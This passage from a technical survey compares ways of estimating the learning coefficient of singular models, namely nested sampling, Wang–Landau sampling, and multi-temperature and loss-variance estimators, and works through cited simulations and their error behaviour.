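Nothing in the loop measures a volume directly. The factor exp(−1/K) comes from ranking. Label each point in the current region with the fraction of the region that has a lower loss. For a random draw this label is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the loss and however many parameters there are. The discarded point has the largest of K such labels, t, and the region that survives is a fraction t of the old one. The largest of K uniform numbers has density K t^(K−1), so log t has mean −1/K and standard deviation 1/K. The steps are independent, and after i replacements

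log V = −(i ± √i)/K.

The K − 1 surviving points are already random draws from the smaller region, so each step needs only one new point.

The run produces a list of excess losses, each with an estimated volume, and λ is the slope of log V against log ε. If m = 1 and r replacements take the excess loss from ε₁ down to ε₂, the estimate is

λ̂ = r / (K log(ε₁/ε₂)), with a relative error of about 1/√r.

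Skilling gives an equivalent formula for the slope of log V against the log-likelihood, which he calls the density of states. He shows that the slope at a given loss equals the inverse temperature β at which the tempered posterior concentrates on that loss. Under the volume law the slope is λ/(nε), so nβε = λ, which is again the mean-loss relation.

The likelihood in Skilling's first example is a ten-dimensional Gaussian of width 0.01, which gives λ = 5, and the prior is uniform over the unit ball. With a single live point, he estimated the log marginal likelihood as −42.7 ± 5.5, while the true value is −37.81. When he placed the same points at their exact volumes, he got −37.60, so nearly all the error came from not knowing the volumes. The same uncertainty affects the slope, so 70 replacements with one live point would give λ as 5 ± 0.6.

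A single run can also be used at any inverse temperature β, provided it has reached low enough loss. Summing the volumes between successive discarded points, each weighted by exp(−nβε), gives the normalizing constant at that β. The same weighted volumes give the mean and variance of the loss, so all five readings of λ can come from one list of discarded points.

Nested sampling has a clear advantage when the loss has a small deep pit inside a broad basin. In Skilling's 20-dimensional example, a spike of width 0.01 sits at the centre of a plateau of width 0.1 and holds 99% of the posterior. He estimates that a sampler that lowers the temperature gradually would need about a billion trials to find the spike, whereas nested sampling needs about 1,600 evaluations with 16 live points, assuming it can sample perfectly below the loss limit. If the spike is off to one side, however, the two regions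 separate while the plateau is still e³⁵ times larger, and no practical number of live points would be enough to find the spike.

### The cost grows with λ

Lowering ε by a factor of a million lowers log V by 13.8λ, which takes about 13.8Kλ replacements. With K = 100, that is about 6,900 replacements at λ = 5 and 1.4 billion at λ = 10⁶.

| λ | K | Replacements | Error in final log V | Error in λ |
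|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 6,900 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 10⁶ | 100 | 1.4 billion | 370 | 27 |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 14 million | 3,700 | 270 |

The last row shows that a large λ doesn't require many live points. One would give λ to within 0.03%, because the long descent averages out the errors. More are useful in practice because survivors supply starting points for new draws, and a small population can lose a whole valley by chance.

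The computation needed for each replacement grows with the number of parameters d. Skilling estimates that a random walk in d dimensions takes about d steps to become independent of its starting point. Since λ is at most d/2, a model with λ = 10⁶ has at least two million parameters, and even with K = 1 the descent would take about 3 × 10¹³ loss evaluations. Westerkamp, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Field Based Bayesian Evidence Inference from Nested Sampling Data*, cite the same quadratic growth in a different form, with total computation proportional to K and to the square of the information gained. The information gained is roughly the logarithm of the factor by which the posterior is smaller than the prior, which is roughly proportional to λ.

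Each of those 3 × 10¹³ evaluations would also require a pass over the whole dataset. The sampler must decide whether each proposed point satisfies the hard limit, and a minibatch would often give the wrong answer when ε is small. SGLD can use noisy minibatch gradients because the noise partly averages out over many steps. Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 such steps per chain on their largest networks.

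Making better use of the recorded losses can somewhat reduce the number of live points needed. Westerkamp and colleagues assume that the curve relating loss to volume is smooth and infer the volumes from the full list of losses after the run. On two synthetic problems, this clearly improved the marginal likelihood estimate when K was below 100, but the method ran into numerical problems above that. Fitting a straight line to log V against log ε requires a stronger assumption of the same type.

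There may also be too little data to follow the volume over six factors of ten in ε. With a million examples, the sampling noise in the training loss is comparable to the excess loss once ε is near 10⁻⁶. To cover six factors of ten above that level, the descent would have to start near ε = 1, where the volume law may not hold yet.

### The slope when the multiplicity is above 1

A straight-line fit gives the wrong λ when the volume law contains a logarithm. The earlier two-parameter example, w₁²w₂² on the unit square, has λ = 0.5 and V = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so

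local slope = ½ − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)).

The local slope is 0.35 at ε = 10⁻², 0.41 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.44 at 10⁻⁶, and it doesn't reach 0.49 until ε is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. A line joining the endpoints at ε = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶ gives a worse estimate of 0.35. Using more live points makes these estimates more precise but doesn't bring them closer to 0.5.

The mean-loss estimator has the same kind of bias, but a nested run makes it easier to notice because the slope keeps rising as ε falls. Detecting the rise takes many live points. In this example, reducing ε by a factor of ten takes only about K replacements, so the slope over that range has an error of about 0.04 when K = 100. With K = 10,000 the error is 0.004, and the whole descent takes about 48,000 replacements, which requires little computation for two parameters. Fitting V = ε^λ (a + b log(1/ε)), which is exact here, would then remove the bias.

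Two-parameter models are good for checking such fits. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact λ at the origin for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. The number of steps grows at most as the square of the polynomial's degree. The paper proposes using these exact values to calibrate sampling-based estimators.

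### Drawing under a hard limit

Everything so far assumes that step 3 is possible. Murray, Ghahramani and colleagues called it the key technical requirement in *Nested sampling for Potts models* (2005), and Skilling leaves it to the user. Drawing points from the whole ball and rejecting those that fail the constraint works only at the start, because the chance of success is V(ε). At λ = 5, that chance is about 10⁻³⁰ once ε has fallen by a factor of a million.

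Poor draws also make the volume count inaccurate. If replacements land too far below the limit, ε falls faster than the count assumes and λ̂ comes out too low, while replacements that stay too close to the limit make λ̂ too high. If the draws are good, the rank of each new point among the live points should be uniformly distributed, which can be checked.

Gradients are of limited help. In *Neural Transport Nested Sampling*, Yallup and Handley (2026) explain that the gradient of the log density inside the limit is that of the prior, which is zero for a uniform prior, and that the density drops abruptly to zero at the edge. Some samplers use the loss gradient to bounce off the edge, but they note that these samplers can be hard to scale robustly.

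*Region samplers* enclose the live points in a shape that is easy to draw from, such as a set of ellipsoids, and reject draws above the limit. This works well in a few dimensions. But if the shape is 10% too wide in every direction, the sampler accepts 39% of its draws in ten dimensions and 0.007% in a hundred. Albert, Balázs and colleagues (2024) say in *A comparison of Bayesian sampling algorithms for high-dimensional particle physics and cosmology* that region samplers become exponentially inefficient above roughly ten dimensions, though the exact point depends on the problem and the code.

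*Constrained Markov chains* copy a surviving point and move the copy around, keeping its loss below the limit, until its position is nearly independent of where it started. The usual method is slice sampling, which picks a random line through the current point, finds a stretch of the line where the loss is under the limit, and jumps to a random place on that stretch. *PolyChord* (2015), by Will Handley and colleagues, is based on slice sampling. According to Albert and colleagues, the computation these chains need grows only linearly with dimension, so they can in principle work in hundreds of dimensions.

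In a long narrow region, though, most lines soon reach the boundary. PolyChord stretches the coordinates to even out the widths, but no single linear stretch can straighten a curved valley or the cross-shaped region around w₁w₂ = 0, and these are the shapes that degenerate minima produce. High dimensions are also a problem in practice. *Evidence Networks* (2023) reports that PolyChord was less accurate in high-dimensional problems than a neural network trained on simulated data to predict ratios of marginal likelihoods, even though PolyChord had the exact likelihood and up to 10⁸ evaluations.

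*Learned proposals* fit a neural network to the live points. The code nessai is a region sampler with a flexible shape. It trains a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into samples resembling its training data, and rejects samples that don't fit. In *Importance nested sampling with normalising flows*, Williams, Veitch and Messenger (2023) drop the hard limit, draw from a mixture of flows, and weight each sample to correct for this. Their marginal likelihoods were unbiased in tests with up to 32 dimensions. On 64 simulated gravitational-wave signals, the new version needed 2.68 times fewer likelihood evaluations than nessai and 13.3 times fewer than dynesty, a widely used code. The weighted share of samples with excess loss below ε would also give V(ε).

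Yallup and Handley reached 165 dimensions by using the network only to supply a direction of drift for a small Langevin step, which an accept-or-reject test then corrects. A badly trained network therefore slows the chain but leaves its target distribution unchanged. Their hardest problem was a cluster of 55 atoms that attract and repel each other, for which each replacement took 165 steps. When they instead used a flow to propose whole new configurations, 15–37% of proposals were accepted for a 13-atom cluster with 39 coordinates, but under 1% for the 55-atom cluster.

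The table compares these results with those for the ten-dimensional Rosenbrock function, which has a curved valley. For each code, Albert and colleagues recorded the run that used the least computation among those that came close enough to a reference answer.

| Problem | How the sampler draws under the limit | Loss evaluations | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock, 10 dimensions | Ellipsoids (MultiNest) | 167,000 | |
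| Rosenbrock, 10 dimensions | Learned region (nessai) | 203,000 | Failed the rank check |
| Rosenbrock, 10 dimensions | Slice sampling (PolyChord) | 2.9 million | |
| Rosenbrock, 10 dimensions | Random walk (dynesty) | 5.1 million | |
| 55 atoms, 165 dimensions | Slice sampling | 480 million | Log normalizing constant 230.7 ± 11.6 |
| 55 atoms, 165 dimensions | Learned drift | 80 million | Log normalizing constant 233.9 ± 0.8 |

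The slice sampler in the cluster test came from *Nested Slice Sampling* (2026), and both methods used 2,048 live points. Doubling that number changed the slice sampler's estimate to 243.0 ± 5.8, so it had not converged. The learned drift took 5.4 hours, while the slice sampler took 144 seconds. Most of the 5.4 hours went to training the network, because the energy of a cluster is very quick to compute. A neural network's loss on a full dataset takes longer to compute, which would favour the method with fewer evaluations.

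As a check, Yallup and Handley also used thermodynamic integration to compute the change in the log normalizing constant between β = 0.6 and β = 1. They got 148.8 ± 0.4, which is close to the 147.5 ± 0.4 from the nested sampling run, though the difference is about twice its standard error.

Yallup and Handley also obtained the heat capacity at every temperature from the same run. The heat capacity is the variance reading of λ, but here it is not a learning coefficient. It peaks at about 149, while a purely quadratic energy in the cluster's 162 free coordinates would give 81. They attribute the peak to the atoms forming a cluster. The reading could approach a local λ only at temperatures low enough to keep the samples around one minimum.

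### Small networks and densities of states

Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022) ran nested sampling on a nine-parameter neural network in *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, using PolyChord with 1,000 live points. The network learns a noisy version of exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 14 prominent posterior modes. With a prior that excludes equivalent rearrangements of the same network, two modes remained, and these make different predictions. They estimated that such calculations are practical up to around 1,000 parameters.

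Their runs covered the whole prior, which would be a problem for estimating a local coefficient. Exact copies of a minimum multiply V by a constant and don't change the slope, but minima with different losses bend the curve, because each stops contributing to V once the loss limit falls below its loss. Restricting the run to a ball around w* avoids most of this, and the restriction is easy to add because the sampler already enforces a hard limit on the loss.

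The Wang–Landau algorithm (2001), an older method from physics, also gives the whole curve. It estimates the density of states, the volume of parameters at each level of loss, by making a random walk visit all levels equally often. The algorithm divides the range of losses into bins and starts with the same volume estimate for each. It accepts a move from one bin to another with probability min(1, old bin's estimate / new bin's estimate), which pushes the walk toward losses with little volume. After each step, it multiplies the current bin's estimate by a factor f > 1. Once the visits are roughly even, it moves f closer to 1 and repeats the process. If the bins have equal width in log ε and m = 1, the logarithm of the bin volume has slope λ against log ε.

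The walk also becomes slow when λ is large. When ε changes by a factor of 10⁶, the volume changes by a factor of e^(13.8λ). A random walk that changes the volume by about a factor of e per move needs roughly (13.8λ)² moves to cross this range once, or 4,800 at λ = 5 and 2 × 10¹⁴ at λ = 10⁶. Skilling also objects that multicanonical sampling, a closely related method that also evens out the visits, lacks the clean error estimate of nested sampling and can't even out the visits if some range of losses contains no parameters.

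*Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) applies Wang–Landau sampling to binary networks of several sizes and depths to see how the structure of the training data changes the curve. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same method to estimate the volume of binary-weight networks at each combination of training and test accuracy. Neither curve can give a learning coefficient, because a network with N binary weights has only 2^N settings, so the share of settings below a given loss falls in jumps and can't shrink smoothly toward zero.

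Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, come closer because they use continuous weights. They estimated the density of states for XOR networks with up to 18 hidden units, the smallest with nine parameters. Plain random sampling was enough, and a combination of Wang–Landau and multicanonical sampling confirmed the results. But their networks have sigmoid outputs, which reach 0 or 1 only when the weights are infinite, and the weights kept drifting throughout training. There is therefore no finite w* with zero loss around which to measure λ.

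None of these studies reports a learning coefficient, and there appears to be no published LLC from a nested-sampling or Wang–Landau run.

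## Expected loss at several temperatures, 2013 to 2022

Most of the computation in a nested-sampling run goes to enforcing a hard limit on the loss. Tempered posteriors have no such limit, and the rate at which their average loss rises with temperature also gives λ. The theory comes from Watanabe's 2013 journal paper introducing WBIC.

### Watanabe's theorem

Let w₀ be a parameter that minimizes the true average loss L, and set β = β₀/log n for some constant β₀. The theorem gives the average total loss under the tempered posterior as

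E_β[nL_n] = nL_n(w₀) + λ/β + U_n √(λ/(2β)) + a remainder that stays bounded.

U_n is a random variable with mean zero whose distribution approaches a Gaussian as n grows. It depends on the training data but not on β. Its variance is below 1 if some parameter setting reproduces the data distribution exactly.

The first two terms follow from the gamma law. The third comes from sampling error in the data, which distorts the gamma density by the factor exp(√(βt) ξ). When β is small, this factor is close to 1 + √(βt) ξ, so it shifts the mean of t by an amount proportional to √β. Dividing by β to recover the total loss gives a term proportional to 1/√β.

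In many models U_n is exactly zero. Resolving the singularities turns the excess loss into a product of even powers u^(2k), and the noise multiplies its square root, u^k. If k is odd for a coordinate that determines λ, u^k changes sign with u and the noise on the two sides cancels. Watanabe calls such models odd. They include all regular models and reduced-rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer.

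Suppose a model learns the mean of a unit-variance Gaussian, parameterized as b², and the true mean is zero. The excess loss is b⁴/2, so λ = ¼. Nothing cancels here, because a sample mean slightly above zero lowers the loss for both positive and negative b. For this model, Watanabe's formula gives U_n a standard deviation of 0.68. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, the estimate of λ from the mean loss then varies by about 0.064 between datasets. The relative error shrinks as 1/√λ, so at λ = 10⁶ it is at most about 0.02% when the variance bound holds.

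### One temperature in place of an integral

The free energy F(1) is the integral of E_β[nL_n] from β = 0 to β = 1, so it is the average height of the loss curve over that range. The curve decreases because its slope is minus a variance, so it equals its average height at exactly one point, β*. By the theorem, the height of the curve above nL_n(w₀) is about λ/β. The average height above nL_n(w₀) is about λ log n. Setting the two equal gives β* ≈ 1/log n. Since λ drops out, WBIC can use this temperature for any model, whatever its singularities.

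The exact β* varies with the data. Watanabe shows that it differs from 1/log n by a relative amount of U_n/√(2λ log n) plus smaller terms. Imai's *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) identifies the constant-order term behind the overestimates that Friel and colleagues found. Correcting for this term reduced the bias in tests on regular and singular models.

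In a regular model, a wide prior is one source of this bias. Making the prior ten times wider raises F by log 10, or about 2.3, per parameter, but it hardly changes the average loss at β = 1/log n. WBIC therefore leaves out most of the penalty for a wide prior. This is a defect when comparing marginal likelihoods but an advantage when estimating λ, which doesn't depend on the prior's width.

Watanabe tested WBIC on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. He compared models with one to six hidden units on each of 100 datasets of 500 examples. WBIC was lowest with three hidden units for every dataset.

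### Two temperatures

Turning WBIC into an estimate of λ requires subtracting nL_n(w₀), which is unknown. The mean-loss estimator substitutes the loss at the trained parameters. Watanabe instead subtracts the average loss at a second temperature:

λ̂ = (E_β₁[nL_n] − E_β₂[nL_n]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

The term nL_n(w₀) is the same at both temperatures and cancels. The noise U_n is also the same at both, so part of its effect cancels. With β₂ = 1.5β₁, the slope has 55% as much data noise as a single reading at β₁. In the b² example, this reduces the variation from 0.064 to 0.035.

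Subtraction amplifies the sampling noise, however. If each chain supplies N independent samples, the gamma law gives the estimate a variance of

(λ/N) (β₁² + β₂²)/(β₂ − β₁)²,

compared with λ/N for the mean-loss estimator with a known reference. The formula agrees well with Imai's simulations in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, where bringing β₂ from 2β₁ to 1.1β₁ raised the standard deviation by a factor of 6.5 at n = 1,000, against a predicted 6.6.

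To save the second run, Watanabe reweights the first. Each sample from β₁ receives a weight exp(−(β₂ − β₁) nL_n), which is the ratio of the two tempered densities up to a constant. The weighted average of nL_n then estimates E_β₂[nL_n]. This works only if the run at β₁ often visits losses that are typical at β₂. Writing r = β₂/β₁, the gamma law gives the effective share of the samples as

((2r − 1)/r²)^λ.

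| β₂/β₁ | Variance from two separate runs, in units of λ/N | Effective share after reweighting, λ = 5 | Effective share after reweighting, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 221 | 96% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 13 | 55% | 0.0008% |
| 2 | 5 | 24% | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5% | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |

Two separate runs should therefore use well-separated temperatures. But reweighting needs a relative temperature gap of about 1/√λ or less, which is around 0.1% at λ = 10⁶.

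When the two temperatures are too far apart, almost all the weight falls on the sample with the lowest loss. With 10,000 samples at λ = 10⁶, the lowest excess total loss is only about 0.4% below the average, whereas actually sampling at 1.5β₁ instead of β₁ would lower the average by a third. The estimate of λ would then be about 12,000 instead of a million. A researcher who saw only this estimate might conclude that the network is very degenerate.

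Watanabe used β₁ = 1/log n and β₂ = 1.5/log n on the regression problem above, for which the exact learning coefficients were already known. He ran the Metropolis algorithm for 50,000 steps to let each chain settle, then kept 2,000 parameter settings, one every 100 steps.

| Hidden units | Half the parameter count | True λ | m | Mean estimate | Standard deviation over 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
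| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 9.93 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 1 | 13.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 2 | 14.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 1 | 15.74 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 2 | 16.53 | 0.88 |

The average errors are below 3%, even where λ is less than half the value a parameter count would give. Watanabe attributes the shortfalls to lower-order terms, including the logarithm when m = 2. The logarithm can't fully explain them, because the estimate for five hidden units is also low and m = 1 there. Uneven weights may contribute, since too few effective samples push the estimate down. At λ = 16 the effective share is 15%, so even 2,000 independent samples would be equivalent to only about 300 at the second temperature.

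### A line through several temperatures

With more than two temperatures, one can plot the average total loss against 1/β and fit a straight line, whose slope estimates λ. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) took this approach with small neural networks. The journal version (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2022) presents the line fit as a simple improvement on Watanabe's estimator, which is the same method with only two temperatures.

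1. For each training set, sample the tempered posterior at several values of β and average nL_n at each.
2. Fit the averages against 1/β by least squares and record the slope.
3. Average the slopes over the training sets.

The algorithm specifies generalized least squares, which accounts for unequal and correlated errors. Hotter chains have noisier averages because the variance of the total loss grows as λ/β². With five chains of N independent samples each, and every β half the previous one, ordinary least squares gives the slope a variance of 1.13λ/N. Weighting each point by β² reduces this to 0.46λ/N. That is still more than double the 0.20λ/N that would result if the loss at the minimum were known and the intercept did not have to be fitted.

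This extra variance hardly matters for a large network, where the much harder problem is getting independent samples from the right distribution. At λ = 10⁶, 100 such samples per chain would give a relative error of less than 0.01% with the weighted fit.

The networks had two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters. Murfet and colleagues generated 1,000 examples from a network of the same form with three, four or five active units. They used a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 50 and sampled with NUTS, discarding 1,000 steps and keeping 20,000 samples. The five values of β were centred on 1/log 20,000, or about 0.10, although 1/log n is 0.145 for n = 1,000. The journal version adds that each problem had three training sets.

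With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, the estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 for three, four and five active units. A ReLU network may have no learning coefficient, because its loss is not smooth enough for the theory. Murfet and colleagues therefore repeated the test with SiLU, a smooth approximation to ReLU, and got nearly identical values. The R² of the fits was between 0.979 and 0.993. Murfet and colleagues interpret the rise from 0.526 to 0.555 as confirming that more complicated data make the singularities simpler. But most of the standard deviations were between 0.02 and 0.03, so the rise is about as large as the noise.

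The estimates are surprisingly low. A regular model with 21 parameters would have λ = 10.5. When all five units are active, the parameters can move in five directions without changing the predictions, because scaling up a ReLU unit's input weights and scaling down its output weight by the same factor cancel out. If the loss is quadratic in the other 16 directions, λ = 8. Murfet and colleagues conclude from their estimate of 0.555 that the loss is not quadratic near the minimum.

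Judging by the network's structure, the chains were probably sampling networks whose hidden units are all switched off instead of networks close to the true one. Near the true parameters, the loss should be quadratic in all 16 directions, because each active unit bends the function along its own distinct line through the input square, so no unit can cancel a small change in another. A network with no active units predicts a constant, and its excess loss on the five-unit problem is only about 0.07. With nβ ≈ 100, the tempered posterior penalizes that by a factor of about e⁷. But under such a wide prior, each unit has an 11% chance of being off over the whole input square, whereas reproducing the true function requires 16 quantities to be about right, so networks with no active units would dominate the samples. These networks have a slope of ½ because only one of their parameters, the output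 bias, is well determined.

If so, the lines were straight because the chains had accurately measured a different region, which one couldn't tell from a high R². Starting the chains at the true parameters and adding a localization penalty would have better tested whether the slope approaches 8.

### When w* is not a minimum

The main advantage of using a slope is that it requires no reference loss L_n(w*). The mean-loss estimator multiplies any error in that loss by nβ, which is about 72,000 for a million examples. If training stops when the loss is still 0.0001 above the nearby minimum, the estimate is too low by about 7.

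Suppose one quadratic direction has curvature h = 0.01, with a penalty of γ = 1 centred on w*, which is 0.1 away from the minimum. The excess loss at w* is 0.00005. If the chain has time to reach equilibrium, it settles close to the minimum, and the mean-loss estimate is −3.1, while the true value is 0.5. The slope estimate at the same temperature is 0.499. The slope estimate is still unreliable if the chain is drifting downhill when averaging begins, because the averages then depend on how far each chain has moved.

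The theorem's reference loss is L_n(w₀), where w₀ minimizes the true loss. Even a fully trained w* can have a different loss, because training minimizes L_n instead. In a regular model that can represent the data, the total loss at the fitted minimum is on average d/2 below the total loss at w₀. Watanabe warns that the gap is much larger than d/2 in singular models and advises against substituting one loss for the other. Estimating the coefficient from the slope of expected loss across temperatures requires no reference loss.

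### What localization does to the slope

A disadvantage of the slope is that a penalty keeping the samples near w* lowers it more than it lowers the mean-loss reading. As the temperature rises, the penalty restricts the samples more, so the loss rises less than it would without the penalty. A quadratic direction with curvature h contributes s/2 to the mean-loss reading, where s = nβh/(nβh + γ), so its average excess total loss is s/(2β). The slope is the derivative of this loss with respect to 1/β. Because s falls as 1/β rises, the derivative is s²/2, the same as the variance reading. At s = ½, the slope is 0.125, half the mean-loss reading of 0.25. For two separated temperatures with shrinkage factors s₁ and s₂, the slope is exactly s₁s₂/2.

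The penalty biases the estimates more when the loss is w⁴. At nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1,000, it lowers the mean-loss estimate from 0.25 to 0.023 and the slope estimate to about 0.005. A network with many soft or degenerate directions could therefore have a slope estimate much lower than its mean-loss estimate, even if both chains sampled perfectly.

One remedy is to make γ proportional to β, so that the penalty weakens as the temperature rises. Then s is the same at every temperature, and a quadratic direction contributes s/2 to the slope. This removes the extra loss from the slope but not the penalty's original bias. The hotter chains can also drift farther from w*.

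### Choosing the range and checking the fit

A wide range of temperatures reduces the sampling variance, but the theorem covers only values of β that are a constant multiple of 1/log n. At much smaller values, the samples fall where the volume law no longer holds, and at values near 1, the data noise returns.

The points on a fitted line come from the same training data, so they share the same U_n. The U_n term is proportional to √(1/β), which is nearly linear over a narrow range of temperatures, so it changes the fitted slope while leaving small residuals. Averaging over independent training sets, as in the procedure of Wei and colleagues, reduces this error in the slope, but running longer chains does not. Researchers studying one trained network usually have only one training set.

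Curvature in the plot can reveal other problems. A localization penalty or a multiplicity above 1 makes the loss rise more slowly at high temperatures, so a straight-line fit has an intercept above the loss at the minimum. For a quadratic direction under a fixed penalty, the intercept of the tangent at β is too high by s(1 − s)/(2β). If w* is a good minimum, comparing the fitted intercept with nL_n(w*) is therefore a useful check that takes almost no extra computation. Repeating the fit with a smaller γ helps to separate the two causes, since the multiplicity doesn't depend on the penalty.

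Step-size errors largely cancel if every chain uses the same η. By Cai's formula for a quadratic direction with full gradients, a finite step adds nearly the same amount to the average total loss at every temperature, so the slope barely changes. A step size that raises the mean-loss estimate from 0.5 to 0.526 changes the slope only to 0.499. If η grows in proportion to 1/β, a natural way to make hotter chains move faster, the errors no longer cancel and the slope also rises to 0.526. Minibatch noise doesn't cancel even at a fixed η. For small steps, it adds an amount proportional to β to the total loss, which lowers the slope by as much as it raises the mean-loss estimate.

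## The variance of the loss as an estimator, 2019 to 2026

Two separate runs give a poor slope when their temperatures are close, because the difference in average loss disappears into the sampling noise. In *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, Imai avoids the subtraction by taking the limit of equal temperatures on paper. With inverse temperatures β and β + Δ, the two-temperature estimator is

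λ̂ = β(β + Δ) (E_β[nL_n] − E_{β+Δ}[nL_n]) / Δ.

As Δ shrinks to zero, the difference divided by Δ becomes minus the derivative of the average total loss with respect to β. That derivative is −Var[nL_n], so the estimator becomes

λ̂ = β² Var[nL_n] = (nβ)² Var[L_n].

Imai's variance estimator uses only one chain, at β = 1/log n, and does not require the loss at the minimum. Its estimates also can't be negative, whereas the mean-loss estimate is negative if the chain's average loss is below the loss at w*. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy physical equations, mentions Imai's estimator as an alternative but uses the mean loss. It warns that imperfect training can make the mean-loss estimates negative.

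### Two sources of error

The training data cause the first error. Differentiating Watanabe's expansion of the average loss with respect to 1/β gives

λ̂ = λ + (U_n/2) √(λβ/2) + smaller terms,

where U_n is the same data-dependent random variable as before. The error is half that of the mean-loss estimator at the same temperature. At β = 1/log n it shrinks as 1/√log n, so the estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges to λ as n grows. But convergence is slow. Going from a thousand examples to a million reduces the error by a factor of only 1.4.

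In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) describe this differentiation as formal. The remainder in the expansion is bounded but can still change quickly with temperature. Imai states that its derivative is small enough but doesn't prove this separately. The result does agree with the gamma law.

Averaging over m independent datasets divides the variance of the estimate by m, and the chains for different datasets can run in parallel. Halving the variance with a single dataset would require squaring n. Imai could generate as many datasets as necessary because the goal was to find λ for a known true distribution, for use in sBIC, a model-selection criterion. A researcher with one trained network and one training set can't average over independent datasets.

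The second error comes from the finite number of samples, and for large networks it is much worse than for the mean loss. Under the gamma law, N independent samples give the estimate a variance of

(2λ² + 6λ)/N,

compared with λ/N for the mean-loss estimator with a known reference. At λ = 5 the two are 80/N and 5/N. When λ is large, the relative error is about √(2/N), whatever the size of the network. With 100 independent samples at λ = 10⁶, the variance estimate has an error of about 14%, while the mean-loss estimate has an error of 0.01%. Getting the variance estimate to within 1% would take 20,000 independent samples.

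Imai also argues that the best temperature for the variance estimator is close to 1/log n. The argument starts from a temperature at which the average loss exactly equals its leading-order formula. But the variance measures the slope of the average loss as a function of temperature, and that slope can differ from the formula's slope even where the two values are equal. The argument therefore doesn't show that the estimate is unbiased at that temperature.

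### The same quantity in physics

*Emergent limits of an indirect measurement from phase transitions of inference* (Tokuda, Nagata and Okada, 2020) derives the same statistic from physics and calls it the "Bayes specific heat". The paper studies how well a few bell-shaped peaks can be recovered from a noisy curve. In its analysis, as the sample size n grows, the statistic approaches a value that doesn't depend on the particular noise if the inverse temperature β is of order 1/log n, but at β = 1 it keeps a random part that doesn't shrink with more data.

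They also found that the statistic can rise above the learning coefficients on both sides of a transition. Each peak has three parameters, so the statistic is 3/2 when a single peak is clearly visible, and it is near zero when the noise is strong enough to hide the peak. It reaches a maximum at noise levels in between. With two overlapping peaks, a second maximum occurs between the noise levels where the statistic is 3/2 and 3.

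A chain that moves between two regions of parameter space can also inflate the variance estimate. If it spends half its time in each region and their average total losses differ by D, the difference adds (βD)²/4 to the estimate. A gap of βD = 4 therefore adds 4, even if λ is much smaller than 4 in both regions. A local estimate needs a chain that stays in one region.

### Imai's simulations

Imai's main test used a mixture of two Gaussians with unit variance, α N(μ₁, 1) + (1 − α) N(μ₂, 1), fitted to data from a single standard Gaussian. The model has three parameters, but its exact λ is 0.75, half of what a parameter count would give. The prior was uniform on α and N(0, 4) on each mean. Imai repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each of five sample sizes, sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table gives the average estimates. The first or only chain is at β₁ = 1/log n in every row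 except the fourth.

| Estimator | Chains | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | S.d. at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, one dataset | 1 | 0.835 | 0.817 | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.764 | 0.139 |
| Variance, average over 10 datasets | 10 | 0.837 | 0.820 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.762 | 0.042 |
| Variance, average over 100 datasets | 100 | 0.835 | 0.817 | 0.806 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.013 |
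| Variance at β = 1 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.845 | 0.837 | 0.813 | 0.786 | 0.272 |
| Two runs, β₂ = 1.1β₁ | 2 | 0.841 | 0.839 | 0.850 | 0.829 | 0.798 | 0.887 |
| Two runs, β₂ = 2β₁ | 2 | 0.863 | 0.853 | 0.824 | 0.799 | 0.777 | 0.137 |
| Two runs, β₂ = 11β₁ | 2 | 0.877 | 0.856 | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.778 | 0.088 |
| One run reweighted, β₂ = 1.1β₁ | 1 | 1.544 | 1.530 | 1.523 | 1.479 | 1.430 | 0.833 |
| One run reweighted, β₂ = 2β₁ | 1 | 1.148 | 1.112 | 1.092 | 1.054 | 1.026 | 0.131 |
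| One run reweighted, β₂ = 11β₁ | 1 | 0.927 | 0.898 | 0.880 | 0.847 | 0.821 | 0.098 |

At n = 1,000 the variance estimator has the smallest bias of the methods that use one or two chains. Averaging over 100 datasets reduces its standard deviation by a factor of ten, as the theory predicts, but does not change the bias of about 0.013. Reducing the bias requires larger datasets.

The variance of the loss has only a small advantage over two separate runs. With β₂ = 11β₁, the two-run estimate has twice the bias of the variance from one dataset but a much smaller spread, and its root-mean-square error is 0.092, compared with 0.140 for the variance. Averaging the variance over two datasets would reduce its error to about 0.10, but would also take two chains.

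The reweighted estimates are suspicious. When β₂ is close to β₁, reweighting a set of samples gives almost the same number as multiplying their variance by β₁². The row for β₂ = 1.1β₁ should therefore be close to the first row, but its average is nearly twice as high and its spread is six times as large. Imai suggests that the approximation behind reweighting causes the bias. A mistake in the calculation seems more likely, because the approximation should be very good at λ = 0.75. Watanabe's own reweighted estimates for reduced-rank regression had average errors below 3%.

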